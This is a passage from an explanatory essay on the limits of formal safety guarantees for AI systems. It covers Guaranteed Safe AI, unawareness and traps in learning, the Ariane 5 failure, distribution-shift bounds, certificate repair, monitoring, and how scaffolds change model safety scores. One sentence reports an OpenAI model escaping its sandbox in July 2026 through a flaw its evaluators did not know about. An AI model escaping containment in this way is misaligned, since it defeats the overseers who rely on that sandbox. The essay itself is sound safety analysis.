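| 0 | None. The assumptions are hidden in the training data. | Recordings of driving in one mostly dry city |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A neural network that predicts what the camera will see next |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, which people test by comparing them with models made by humans | Machine-written theories of tyres and weather, compared with an engineer's |
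| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The same theories after engineers have checked every part |
| 4 | Models that somebody has proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics | Braking distances derived from the physics of rubber and ice |
| 5 | None. The safety claim covers all possible worlds. | The software never requests more than 6 m/s |

Level 5 avoids the need to describe the environment, but people can infer very little about what the vehicle will hit from a claim that holds in every possible world. Level 4 requires more than physics. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws, so people have to infer them from observation. The paper expects designers to mix levels, with rigorous models of the equipment and weaker ones of society.

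The paper proposes using nondeterminism to model uncertainty without known probabilities, often called Knightian uncertainty. The model gives a set of actions a person might take, without probabilities, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe for each of them. This doesn't require an accurate theory of human behaviour, which, according to the paper, probably couldn't also be made understandable.

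This is over-approximation again, and it can severely limit the vehicle's speed. Suppose a pedestrian stands one metre from the vehicle's path and might walk into it at any moment, at up to 1.5 m/s. They could be in the way after two-thirds of a second. A vehicle braking at μg takes v/(μg) seconds to stop, so to stop in that time it can go no faster than 4.6 m/s on dry asphalt, even if it reacts instantly. If the engineers also assume a friction of 0.1, the limit is 0.65 m/s, about half of walking pace. Human drivers pass pedestrians much faster than that because they assume that people on the pavement will mostly stay there. The engineers can add that assumption to the model, but then the model no longer covers everything that people do.

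### The dispute over feasibility

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody will obtain strong guarantees of this sort about the physical world in the near term. He points to the computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal methods to check the computer's design for internal errors, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only a fifth of the risk.

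Dickson thinks the serious AI threats are far harder to model than a landing, because they involve human bodies and minds. He argues that knowing whether an unfamiliar virus would harm people would require simulating its effects on a body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell. The model would also need data about its starting conditions. Google researchers finished mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain in 2024, about a millionth of the whole, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. Dickson expects AI to help write proofs, but sees much less evidence that it will soon help with the modelling.

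Defenders of the programme have replied that Dickson held it to too high a standard. Agustin Martinez Suñe objected to his claim that it promises a failure rate of zero, since the safety requirement can itself be a limit on the probability of harm. The objection is correct, but to calculate that probability, people would still need a model they trusted.

Another reply is that designers can set a narrower requirement. A DNA synthesiser does not need a model of the human body if it only has to refuse every sequence on a list of dangerous ones. This helps, and a similar narrowing explains how the friction limit could replace a theory of ice. But the difficulty moves from modelling the environment to writing the requirement, because a harmful sequence missing from the list would pass.

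*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. Its most interesting answer is that an AI could threaten humanity only by reliably carrying out complicated plans, and if that is possible, people should also be able to build sufficiently accurate models. This inference is weak because a safety model has to be right about every plan that would work, while an attacker needs to be right about only one. Systems can also do serious harm by accident, without predicting anything well.

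The argument continued in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the programme. One commenter asked how anybody could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. It is easy to produce one that assumes any message might make a person do anything, but it would be useless because no chatbot could pass a safety check against it. Another comment called the claim that sound over-approximations with any real content are feasible "risible". It added that monitoring a system in use, though an excellent idea, would be pointless if its designers really had a guarantee. This objection applies only to an unconditional guarantee. If the vehicle's guarantee depends on friction staying above 0.1, a sensor that checks the friction is useful. A more sympathetic commenter thought most of the programme was in its infancy but saw promise in securing software,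 where people design much of the environment themselves.

ARIA has funded projects in this area through its Safeguarded AI programme, but less than a year after the paper appeared, even a defender granted that there were no compelling demonstrations yet. In 2026, Jie Zou and colleagues published a step towards an assurance framework based on causal world models. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI can write the environment models, which the programme will probably need it to do if it is to cover many situations.

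Researchers gave five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, written descriptions of nine simple games and asked for a formal model of each game. The formal model had to state the players, the possible states and actions, the probability of each outcome, and what each player can observe. Each language model made three attempts per game, producing 135 formal models in total. A mechanical audit checked whether each one ran and was consistent, for example whether its probabilities added up to one, and 134 passed. Only 28 of those matched the researchers' reference. The average agreement was 0.37, where 1 is perfect.

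The most common fault was inventing details. In one bidding game, Claude Opus 5 added bid amounts that the instructions had ruled out, which increased its model of the game to 101 states. All 27 of the models it wrote passed the audit, yet it had the lowest average agreement of the five language models, at 0.17. All 135 models also passed an automated checklist of what each should contain, so the checklist did not detect the differences either.

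The low scores probably overstate the problem. People can formalise the same game in several reasonable ways, and the comparison penalised models that merely divided the states more finely than the reference did. Djaffal and colleagues also did not measure whether the differences would have led to unsafe plans. For a conservative model, invented possibilities matter less than missing ones, because they mostly reduce performance, while a safety proof based on an over-approximation needs the model to include everything that can really happen. But the models also left out much of the reference structure, reproducing on average between 31% and 56% of it, depending on the language model.

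## Whether future environments can be foreseen

The premise about foresight concerns conditions that do not exist yet and possibilities that nobody has thought of. Given enough time, the delivery vehicle's engineers could measure every slope and icy patch on this year's routes, but they cannot measure next year's.

### Risk, uncertainty and unawareness

Some future events are easy to plan for even though nobody knows when they will happen. Suppose a fleet of vehicles covers 10,000 kilometres a day, and years of records show one flat tyre per 20,000 kilometres. The engineers can expect a flat tyre every other day and include it in their calculations. A flat tyre is a *risk*, because they know what can happen and how probable it is.

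They know less about whether the council will resurface a street with something slippery. They can describe the event, but they have no records from which to work out its probability. This is called Knightian uncertainty. The economist Frank Knight separated it from risk in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921) to explain why businesses earn profits that, in classical theory, competition should eliminate.

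*Unawareness* means not having conceived of a possibility at all. Nobody can give a current example of their own unawareness, because naming it would end it, but past examples are easy to find. Programmers often install software packages by name from public collections. Security engineers in 2015 would have worried about attackers tampering with those packages, but few would have worried about attackers registering unused package names in the hope that an AI coding agent would make up the same name and install the attacker's package. Krentsel and colleagues report that attackers now do this.

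Engineers can include a risk in a probability bound or prove a system safe under every possibility they have listed, but neither method works directly on a possibility they haven't listed.

Unawareness also comes in degrees. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2021) starts from the puzzle that new possibilities take people by surprise, yet people seem to learn which situations are likely to surprise them. Engineers who have run vehicles in one town for five years should expect fewer surprises than engineers who have just moved to a city with trams and a winter carnival. The second group can run their vehicles more slowly at first, even if they don't know what they are guarding against.

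### A mathematical model of unawareness

A *Markov decision process* is a standard model of an agent making repeated choices. It has a set of states S and a set of actions A. If the agent takes action a in state s, it moves to state s′ with probability P(s, s′, a) and receives a reward R(s, s′, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action given what has happened so far.

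By 2002, computer scientists had algorithms that learn to act near-optimally in any such process with finitely many states and actions. One of them, RMAX, treats any action the agent has not tried often enough as if it gave the highest possible reward, so the agent tries it. But these algorithms assume that the agent knows which actions it can take.

*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) removed this assumption. Its agent starts out aware of only some states and actions, and has a special action, *explore*, which may reveal a new action. D(j, t) is the probability that the agent finds a new action on its t-th attempt, given that j actions remain to be found and the earlier attempts failed. This probability can rise with each failure, as when someone looking for the power button on a new phone has fewer places left to check. It can also fall, as when a mathematician keeps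 failing to find a proof and may start to suspect that none exists.

Suppose that exactly one action remains to be found, and that D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)². The chance of success is 1/4 on the first attempt, 1/9 on the second and 1/16 on the third. The probability that the first t attempts all fail is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9) … (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1)).

The probability that the agent has not found the missing action is about 55% after ten attempts, and it stays above 50% however long the agent searches. This can be true even when the agent knows the action exists and what its exact reward is.

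If the chances fall more slowly, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the probability that all t attempts fail is 1/(t + 1), which drops to 1% after 99 attempts and keeps falling towards zero. The two cases differ because 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … adds up to only about 0.64, while 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit. Halpern and his colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal behaviour if D(1, t) is always below 1 and its sum over all attempts is finite. They also proved that if the sum is infinite, their algorithm, URMAX, learns to behave near-optimally without knowing how many states or actions there are.

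Learning may take a very long time. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (Rong, Halpern and Saxena, 2020) gives the exact condition for learning in polynomial time, which roughly means that the time needed does not grow too sharply with the size of the problem. The sum of the first T chances must grow at least as fast as some multiple of the logarithm of T. The series 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on just meets this condition.

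These results are less reassuring about safety than they look. URMAX needs D as an input, and it is hard to see where an agent would get the probability of discovering something it has never conceived of. In Halpern and colleagues' example of learning to fly a helicopter, engineers can divide the possible control movements into a finite set and search it at random, so the chance of success stays constant. But an agent that can list the movements only doesn't know which of them are useful, while the security engineer in 2015 had no such list.

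Exploring is also harmless in the model, because the explore action never changes the agent's state. For a real robot, Rong and colleagues count an action as known if engineers programmed it in or the robot has simulated it, and they classify actions that destroy the robot as useless. The robot can therefore crash a simulated helicopter repeatedly without harm, but the accuracy of what it learns about crashing depends on the simulator, which is another environment model.

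The definition of success is also weak. Halpern and his colleagues judge the agent against the long-run average reward that the best policy gets from the *worst* starting state. Suppose one state is a *trap*, which the agent cannot leave and where it gets no reward. The trap is then the worst starting state, so the standard is zero, and an agent whose own actions lead it into the trap still meets that standard.

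### Why environments change

Some changes come from ordinary maintenance and replacement. For example, a mechanic might fit the delivery vehicle with harder tyres that last longer but grip less. The vehicle's braking guarantee would then lose its basis, even if nobody had changed the software.

Other people also respond to the system. Drivers, for example, may become more aggressive around self-driving cars. Attackers deliberately look for whatever a defence fails to cover, so how often an attack has happened in the past is a poor guide to how often it will happen in future. An attack that has never happened can become common within days of somebody discovering that it works.

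Deployment can create new conditions. Nobody had a reason to register invented package names until coding agents were common enough to install them, so no test before the agents' release could have measured how often this attack occurred. Physical wear can also change conditions, without anybody adapting to the deployment. If 200 vehicles brake at the same junction every day, their tyres may polish the asphalt until its friction falls below the 0.3 that the guarantee assumed. A trial with three vehicles would not reveal this. The engineers could still foresee it, since people know that traffic wears roads, but they would have to consider how the whole fleet changes the road as well as how the road affects a single vehicle.

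### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to software that had worked on the previous rocket, Ariane 4.

Ariane 5 carried two identical units for measuring its position and movement, one active and one in reserve. Part of their software aligned the instruments before launch. On Ariane 4, this part kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that launch teams could quickly restart a countdown that had stopped in its last few seconds. They had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but its developers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

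The alignment software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into an integer, and the conversion failed if the number was too large. Engineers had found seven variables that might cause such an error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, including this one, partly to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

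The reasoning was right for Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the number exceeded the limit. The reserve unit shut down first, because its specification required it to stop after any error. The active unit ran the same software and shut down a twentieth of a second later. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

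A sound assumption about one environment therefore failed in another, but the accident is weak evidence that nobody can foresee new environments. Ariane 5's developers had data on its planned flight path, but the project partners had agreed to leave this data out of the units' requirements. The Inquiry Board found that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault, and simulations after the accident reproduced it. The source code also didn't explain why the three variables were unprotected, so outside reviewers could not easily notice that the decision depended on Ariane 4's flight path. People didn't check an assumption against facts they already had, and they can correct that mistake.

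### Learning after deployment, and the two doors

Since people will miss some conditions, it seems natural to let the system learn about them in use. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot that does this. If someone asks it for a heated chicken burger and its environment model contains no burger, a language model proposes hypotheses, such as that there is a burger in the fridge, or that a certain button on the microwave adds heating time. Most hypotheses specify when the robot can check them, such as when it is standing in front of the open fridge, and the robot makes a single plan for checking the hypotheses and carrying out the task.

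The robot can discover things that its programmers left out, but it checks only hypotheses that the language model generates, and it accepts a hypothesis as true if there is no condition for checking it. It can look in a fridge without doing harm, but it may have to press an unfamiliar button to find out what the button does, and that could be harmful.

Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes the extreme case, in which an agent must open one of two doors. In one possible world, the left door leads to a reward of 1 in every later round and the right door leads to 0 forever. In the other, the doors are reversed. The agent cannot observe anything before choosing that tells it which world it is in. An agent that knew would have a total reward of m after m rounds, but whichever door a policy picks, there is a world in which it gets nothing.

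Choosing at random does not solve the problem. If the agent opens the left door with probability p, it dies with probability p in one world and 1 − p in the other, so in at least one world its chance of dying is 50% or more. Learning does not help either, because the agent gets its first informative observation only after it has chosen a door. More time to think would not help, since even an infinitely fast computer would have no more information about the doors.

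An agent could start with beliefs about which worlds are more likely. People use such beliefs when they avoid an unfamiliar cliff because it resembles other drops. But the beliefs protect the agent only if they suit the world it is in. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) considers an ideal agent that gives every computable world some probability and maximises its expected reward. Whatever the agent does first, there is a world in which that action leads to permanent misery and any other first action leads to permanent bliss. Someone who gave that world nearly all the probability would judge the ideal agent's performance to be almost as bad as possible.

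The two-door example assumes that the agent must open a door and that no clue exists. In practice, a robot may be able to wait, look through a keyhole or hand the decision to someone else. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), for example, describes an agent that defers to a mentor. Real hazards also often give a clue. The example therefore shows that learning cannot deal with every unforeseen environment, but it does not show how many real environments meet both assumptions.

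Theorems about learning often avoid traps by assuming that the environment is *ergodic*. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, explain this as the assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other, and so recover from every mistake. They studied agents without this assumption. They proved that, if no course of action brings near-maximum rewards forever, an agent that is certain to become optimal in every computable environment will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. The second outcome can also be bad, since an autopilot that can no longer crash the plane has probably lost control of it.

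An agent guaranteed to become optimal in every environment has to keep trying everything, because any option it ignored might be rewarded in some environment. An agent with more modest aims could avoid this, but would lose the guarantee.

In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) write an agent's chance of avoiding every trap as the product (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)(1 − ε₃) …, where each ε is the risk at one step. With a constant risk of one in a thousand, the agent has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 steps and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000. It has some chance of surviving forever only if the risks add up to a finite number. But it is certain to discover a missing action only if its chances of discovery add up to infinity. Suppose that it can search only by trying things out in the real world, and that the risk of each attempt is at least one-hundredth of the chance of discovery.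 If the chances of discovery add up to infinity, so do the risks. Because the agent never knows whether anything is left to find, it keeps searching even after it has found everything, and eventually falls into a trap.

In one simulated experiment, Shaik and Venkataraman trained a robot arm to move objects around a table without anybody putting back the ones it knocked off. As the target positions moved closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with the object permanently out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. They then added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects fell off the table as often as before, but the arm never lost one permanently. By adding the shelf, the researchers made the environment recoverable without having to predict which mistakes the robot would make.

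### What stays the same

The shelf suggests, as a broader reply to the premise, that people need not foresee every detail of the future because the laws of physics and the limits engineers build into machines will still apply. A 50-kilogram delivery vehicle travelling at 6 m/s has a kinetic energy of 900 joules, about what it would have after falling 1.8 metres. It cannot deliver more than that in a collision, even with an object that nobody has invented yet.

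Physical laws hold in every environment, but limits set by equipment or operating conditions may not. Conservation of energy will hold on any road, but on its own it gives a very loose bound, because the vehicle could in principle release everything stored in its battery. The useful bound of 900 joules depends on a speed limiter, which can fail or be incomplete. If the limiter restrains only the motor and the brakes fail on a hill, a descent of 10 metres could add up to 4,900 joules. The engineers of Ariane 5 also believed that some of their variables were physically limited, but the limit on horizontal velocity came from Ariane 4's flight path.

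Engineers can guard against direct physical harm by one machine without foreseeing its cause, when a limit on speed, force, energy or reach caps the damage. They can measure these quantities and inspect the parts that enforce the limit. For example, they can restrict how hard a vehicle could hit a pedestrian without knowing why it might swerve towards one.

Limits on a machine's behavior provide weaker assurance when many machines act together. A fleet of 200 vehicles could wear a junction smooth even if each vehicle obeyed its limits. The assurance is also weaker when something is actively looking for a way around the limits. For example, the OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox in July 2026 found a flaw its evaluators did not know about.

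Limits are least effective against harm done through information. A bank can cap an AI agent's payments at £100 a day, and as long as the cap holds, even a type of fraud invented next year cannot cost the customer more than that each day. But if the agent can read a confidential document and send messages, one short message may be enough to reveal the document's most important contents.

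## What distribution shift does to a guarantee

A safety guarantee can fail even when a system meets no new conditions, if the mix of familiar ones changes. Suppose the delivery vehicle has a camera and a program that judges whether each stretch of road is slippery. The program misjudges 0.1% of stretches by day and 2% at night. The engineers test it on a mix of 95% daytime and 5% night-time driving, and measure an error rate of about 0.2%. Then a restaurant starts using the vehicle for evening deliveries, so half of its driving is at night and the error rate rises to about 1%.

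The night driving example is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the probability distribution of inputs in training or testing and the one in use. The engineers knew about night driving and had tested it, but a shift can involve only familiar inputs in new proportions. Engineers can also be unaware of an input without there being a shift. For example, if leaves stick to the lens as often in use as they did in the tests, the measured error rate is still right even if nobody has noticed the leaves.

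### Covariate, label and concept shift

*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines a distribution shift as a difference in P(X, Y) between the training data and the data in use. X is what the system receives, such as a camera image, Y is the correct answer, such as "slippery", and P(X, Y) is the probability of each combination of the two. Researchers sort shifts by which part of P(X, Y) changes.

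*Covariate shift* changes P(X), how often each input occurs, but not P(Y | X), the correct answer for a given input. In the evening deliveries, for example, dark images have become more common, but a dark image of an icy road still shows an icy road. Liu and colleagues describe a program that learns to recognise chairs and bikes from photographs and then has to recognise them in paintings.

*Label shift* changes P(Y), how often each answer is the correct one, but not P(X | Y), what the inputs look like for a given answer. Suppose that 1% of stretches are icy in autumn and 20% in January, and that ice looks the same in both. If the program misses 10% of icy stretches and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others, its overall error rate rises from about 1.1% to 2.8%. Missed ice, the more dangerous error, increases proportionally more, from 1 in 1,000 stretches to 20 in 1,000.

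*Concept shift* changes P(Y | X), so the same input now has a different correct answer. The council might resurface a road with a material that looks exactly like the old asphalt but is slippery when wet. Or a mechanic might fit harder tyres that slip on surfaces that used to be safe for this vehicle. The images are the same as before in both cases, so nobody can detect the change from the images alone.

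Real shifts are often mixtures. Winter brings darker images and more ice, and perhaps a change of tyres as well.

### How much risk a shift permits

If engineers know how large a shift is, they can limit the damage without knowing anything else about it. Let z stand for a situation, meaning an input together with its correct answer. P(z) is its probability in the tests and Q(z) its probability in use. The loss ℓ(z) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how badly the system does in that situation, and the risk is the average loss. Then

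risk in use − tested risk = Σ [Q(z) − P(z)] × ℓ(z),

where Σ adds up over all situations. A situation that is rarer in use than in the tests contributes zero or less, so dropping it cannot make the sum smaller. In the other situations the loss is at most 1, so replacing ℓ(z) with 1 cannot make the sum smaller either. This leaves the total of Q(z) − P(z) over the situations that have become more common. That total is the *total variation distance* between P and Q, written TV(P, Q). It ranges from 0 to 1, and it also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of situations. Therefore

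risk in use ≤ tested risk + TV(P, Q).

If the tested risk is 0.1% and the distance is 0.05, the risk in use can be as high as 5.1%, or 51 times the tested risk. It gets that high if 5% of the vehicle's driving moves from stretches that the program judges correctly to stretches that it gets wrong. Even if the engineers improve the program until its tested risk is 0.01%, the upper limit on the risk in use only falls to 5.01%.

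But the distance does not predict how much harm a shift will do. If the same 5% of driving moves to other stretches that the program judges correctly, the risk stays at 0.1%. For the evening deliveries, the distance is 0.45, so the bound permits an error rate of about 45%, although the real one is about 1%. A new camera might print a date stamp in the corner of every image. None of its images could have come from the old camera, so the distance is 1 and the bound permits any risk, even though the program may still work as well as before.

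### What engineers cannot measure without labels

To calculate this distance, engineers would need to know the correct answers in deployment, because P and Q are distributions of inputs together with their answers. They usually have plenty of new inputs but few *labels*, meaning inputs whose correct answer somebody has established. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, therefore looked for a bound that separates what people can learn from unlabelled inputs from what they cannot. It applies to programs that sort inputs into two classes, such as slippery and not slippery:

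ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ.

S is the controlled environment, T is the deployment environment, and h is the program. H is the set of all programs the designers' training method could have produced, such as all versions of a neural network that differ only in their weights.

- ε_T(h) is the program's error rate in deployment, which the engineers want to know.
- ε_S(h) is its error rate in the controlled environment.
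- ½d(S, T) compares how often programs in H disagree with each other. For any two of them, take the rate at which they disagree in the controlled environment and the rate in deployment. This term is the largest difference between those two rates that any pair produces.
- λ is the lowest combined error, ε_S plus ε_T, that any single program in H could achieve.

To prove the bound, let h* be the program with the lowest combined error. In deployment, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at a rate at most ½d(S, T) higher in deployment than in the controlled environment. In the controlled environment, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound, where λ is the sum of h*'s two error rates.

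The engineers can measure ε_S(h) from their tests. They can estimate a distance such as d(S, T) without labels by mixing images from the two environments and training a second program to tell which environment each image came from. If it does no better than chance, the environments look alike to programs of that kind. Unlike total variation, this distance excludes changes that no program in H can detect. However, Ben-David and colleagues note that finding the best such program is computationally intractable for most reasonable choices of H, and using a mediocre one underestimates the distance.

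Estimating the distance from a limited number of images adds another term to the bound,

4 √[(2V ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m],

where m is the number of unlabelled images from each environment, δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails, and V is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible the programs in H are. With a million images from each, V = 1,000 and δ = 5%, this term is about 0.68. It permits an error rate of 68% before the engineers have counted anything else, and a modern neural network is far more flexible than V = 1,000. The bound explains what a low error rate in deployment depends on, but it rarely gives a number that anybody could put in a certificate.

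λ is the term that engineers cannot measure without labels from deployment, because it includes an error rate there. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds terms of this sort in bounds of many different designs. According to *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021), λ is zero if the correct answers follow the same rule in both environments and some program in H follows that rule exactly. Ben-David and colleagues expected it to be small in the cases they cared about. Their example is a spam filter that moves to a new user, who receives different email but mostly agrees with other people about what spam is.

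Under concept shift, λ can be large even when the tested error rate and d(S, T) are small. Suppose new asphalt changes the correct answer for 20% of the images, but the images look the same and are equally common. The program's tested error rate is still 0.1% and d(S, T) is zero, so everything the engineers can measure without new labels suggests the program is safe, but its real error rate is about 20%. λ is at least 20% because no program can give both the old and the new correct answers for those images.

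Even a few labelled examples from deployment help. Suppose designers train the program to minimise a weighted error, with weight α on examples from deployment and 1 − α on examples from the controlled environment. Ben-David and colleagues prove that this weighted error differs from the deployment error by at most (1 − α)(½d(S, T) + λ). A larger α therefore makes the unknown λ matter less, but the designers then rely more on a small and possibly unrepresentative set of deployment examples.

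Hospitals learned the value of such labels from the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that the health-records company Epic supplied to hundreds of American hospitals. It estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic had reported an accuracy between 0.76 and 0.83, measured as the probability that the program scores a patient with sepsis higher than one without it. Guessing would score 0.5. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues compared the program's scores with the outcomes of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and measured an accuracy of 0.63. At one commonly used alert level, the program raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

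Differences between the patients may not explain the whole drop, because Epic and Wong's team also defined sepsis differently. Both problems seem to have influenced Epic's later changes. The health news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model, adopted a more standard definition of sepsis, and begun advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it.

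### What happens to certificates

Engineers can get a better guarantee by letting a system abstain on some requests. A *selective predictor* answers only when its confidence is above some threshold. Its *precision* is the share of its answers that are correct, and its *coverage* is the share of requests that it answers. Engineers can certify a precision of at least 90% by checking a random sample of its answers. 29 correct answers out of 29 are enough for 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for the vehicle's 3,000 stops.

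In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how changing conditions affect such certificates. They used CLINC, a collection of requests to a digital assistant, some of which are out of scope, meaning the assistant has no function for them. They trained five models, repeated the experiment 30 times with each, and set a target precision of 90%. Out-of-scope requests made up 6.25% of the data from which they drew the certification samples.

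When they raised that share to 30%, which is a label shift, the precision of the old policy fell to 75.3%. They repaired the certificate by *reweighting* the old examples, counting each one more or less heavily to match the new proportions. The delivery vehicle's engineers could do the same for night driving. They would count each night-time test ten times (50% ÷ 5%) and each daytime test about half (50% ÷ 95%). This would give the true error rate of about 1% without new tests. In the experiment, exact reweighting restored precision to 93.5%, but the assistant then answered only 45.5% of requests. Exact reweighting also requires knowing the new proportions. When the researchers estimated them instead, the assistant answered 68.7% of requests with a precision of 86.7%, which is below the target.

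Concept shift did more damage. The researchers simulated it by turning some of the assistant's confident, correct answers into errors while leaving the requests unchanged. Reweighting cannot help here because the proportions of different requests stay the same. When 5% of these answers became errors, certifying again with new labels brought precision back to 91.3%, at a coverage of 51.7%. At 10%, they could not issue a certificate in any repetition, which is roughly what one would expect because the target allowed only 10% of answers to be wrong. These shifts were artificial, so they do not tell us how often real ones are this bad, but they show that the size of a shift matters less than its kind, since a rise in out-of-scope requests from 6% to 30% was repairable and a much smaller change in the correct answers was not.

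A shift can also greatly increase the number of examples needed for a new certificate, even if the system still meets its target. Priye and colleagues calculated how many examples engineers would need for an 80% chance of certifying a precision of 90%, with fifty groups of requests certified separately. They would need 450 examples per group if the true error rate is 5%, but 13,407 if it rises to 9%, which is still within the target.

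### Noticing a shift

Engineers could instead monitor the system and stop it when conditions change. A monitor that checks only inputs can detect covariate shift, and sometimes label shift, because more ice means more images that look icy. It can't detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. To detect that, people have to check some of the system's answers, and small changes are hard to see in a small sample. Suppose a system's error rate rises from 5% to 7.5% and people check 100 answers. They should expect seven or eight errors instead of five, but a system with an error rate still at 5% would make eight or more about one time in eight. If the monitor tests for changes repeatedly, each test also needs a stricter threshold, or the monitor will eventually raise a false alarm.

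Priye and colleagues built a monitor of this sort, which watched two signals at 40 checkpoints and obtained correct answers for 5% of the traffic. When the researchers turned 2.5% of the assistant's confident, correct answers into errors, the monitor detected the change within 2,000 probes in only 11.3% of cases. A longer run would presumably have detected it more often, but the assistant would have given more wrong answers in the meantime. A monitor can limit how long a broken guarantee stays in use, which may be enough when an error misdirects a request, but it helps much less when one error can kill someone.

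### A gate for robot arms

*BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a gate's guarantee holds under changes it was not calibrated for. The study used simulated robot arms controlled by neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The software generates several candidate movements and picks the one that scores best, and the gate decides whether to carry it out or abstain. A movement counted as unsafe mainly when the arm pressed harder than a limit based on expert demonstrations of the same task. Without the gate, 8.6% of movements were unsafe. The gate was supposed to keep the unsafe share of the movements it allowed below 5%.

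Under the calibration conditions, the median unsafe rate across many random divisions of the data was 2.7%, and the gate allowed 78% of movements. The paper claims that the bound survived four shifts, but one of the four is this unshifted baseline. The other three raised the unsafe rate, though not past 5%. It was 3.8% with objects left out of the calibration, 4.1% after a change in a temperature setting that affects task difficulty, and 4.4% in a different family of tasks.

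The gate failed when the researchers increased the random noise that the software adds to produce candidate movements. They had calibrated the gate for noise levels from 0.02 to 0.20. At 0.25, the median unsafe rate was 8.7%, and the gate allowed 84% of movements instead of 78%, even though more of them were unsafe. Engineers can easily prevent this failure because noise is a software setting, and they can refuse to run the robot outside the calibrated range. But no setting shows them how far somebody's kitchen differs from the simulator.

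The gate's successes are weaker than they look. In the three shifts that it survived, the unsafe rate was within 5% in only 78% to 81% of the random divisions, compared with 86% when there was no shift. On three tasks kept out of the gate's training, the median unsafe rates were 5.2%, 5.7% and 9.4%, all above 5%, although the paper counts two of the three as within the bound. The guarantee also has a flaw unrelated to shift. The calibration formula limits the share of *all* proposed movements that are both allowed and unsafe, but the theorem is about the share of *allowed* movements that are unsafe. If 5% of all movements are allowed and unsafe, and the gate allows 78%, then 6.4% of the allowed movements are unsafe.

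### The same model in different software

Developers often test a language model by sending it questions directly, then deploy it inside a *scaffold*, software that gives it tools, splits up its tasks or has it criticise its own drafts. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much scaffolds change safety scores. It tested the February 2026 versions of six models on the same questions, asked directly and through three scaffolds, and collected 60,112 scored answers. The questions tested for social bias, belief in common misconceptions, agreeing with users to please them, and refusing harmless requests.

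Two of the scaffolds made little difference on average. The models answered safely 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% in a scaffold that let them reason in steps and use simple tools, and 75.0% in one that added a critic. Gringras had decided in advance to treat rates within two percentage points of each other as equivalent. This is good evidence that a large shift can be harmless. The tool-using scaffold added text to the instructions for every question, so no input was the same as before and the total variation distance was 1, as with the date-stamping camera.

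The third scaffold split each question into parts, sent the parts to separate copies of the model and combined their replies. This reduced the safe share to 68.6%. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and the splitting step usually left out the answer options. Gringras then ran a version that passed the options to every copy. It recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models but none for Llama 4, so the missing options probably explain much of the loss but not all of it.

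The averages also hide large changes in opposite directions. On the questions about pleasing users, the splitting scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The critic appeared to have no effect on average, but it raised models' accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6% on bias questions that had no clear answer and lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% on those where the passage gave the answer.

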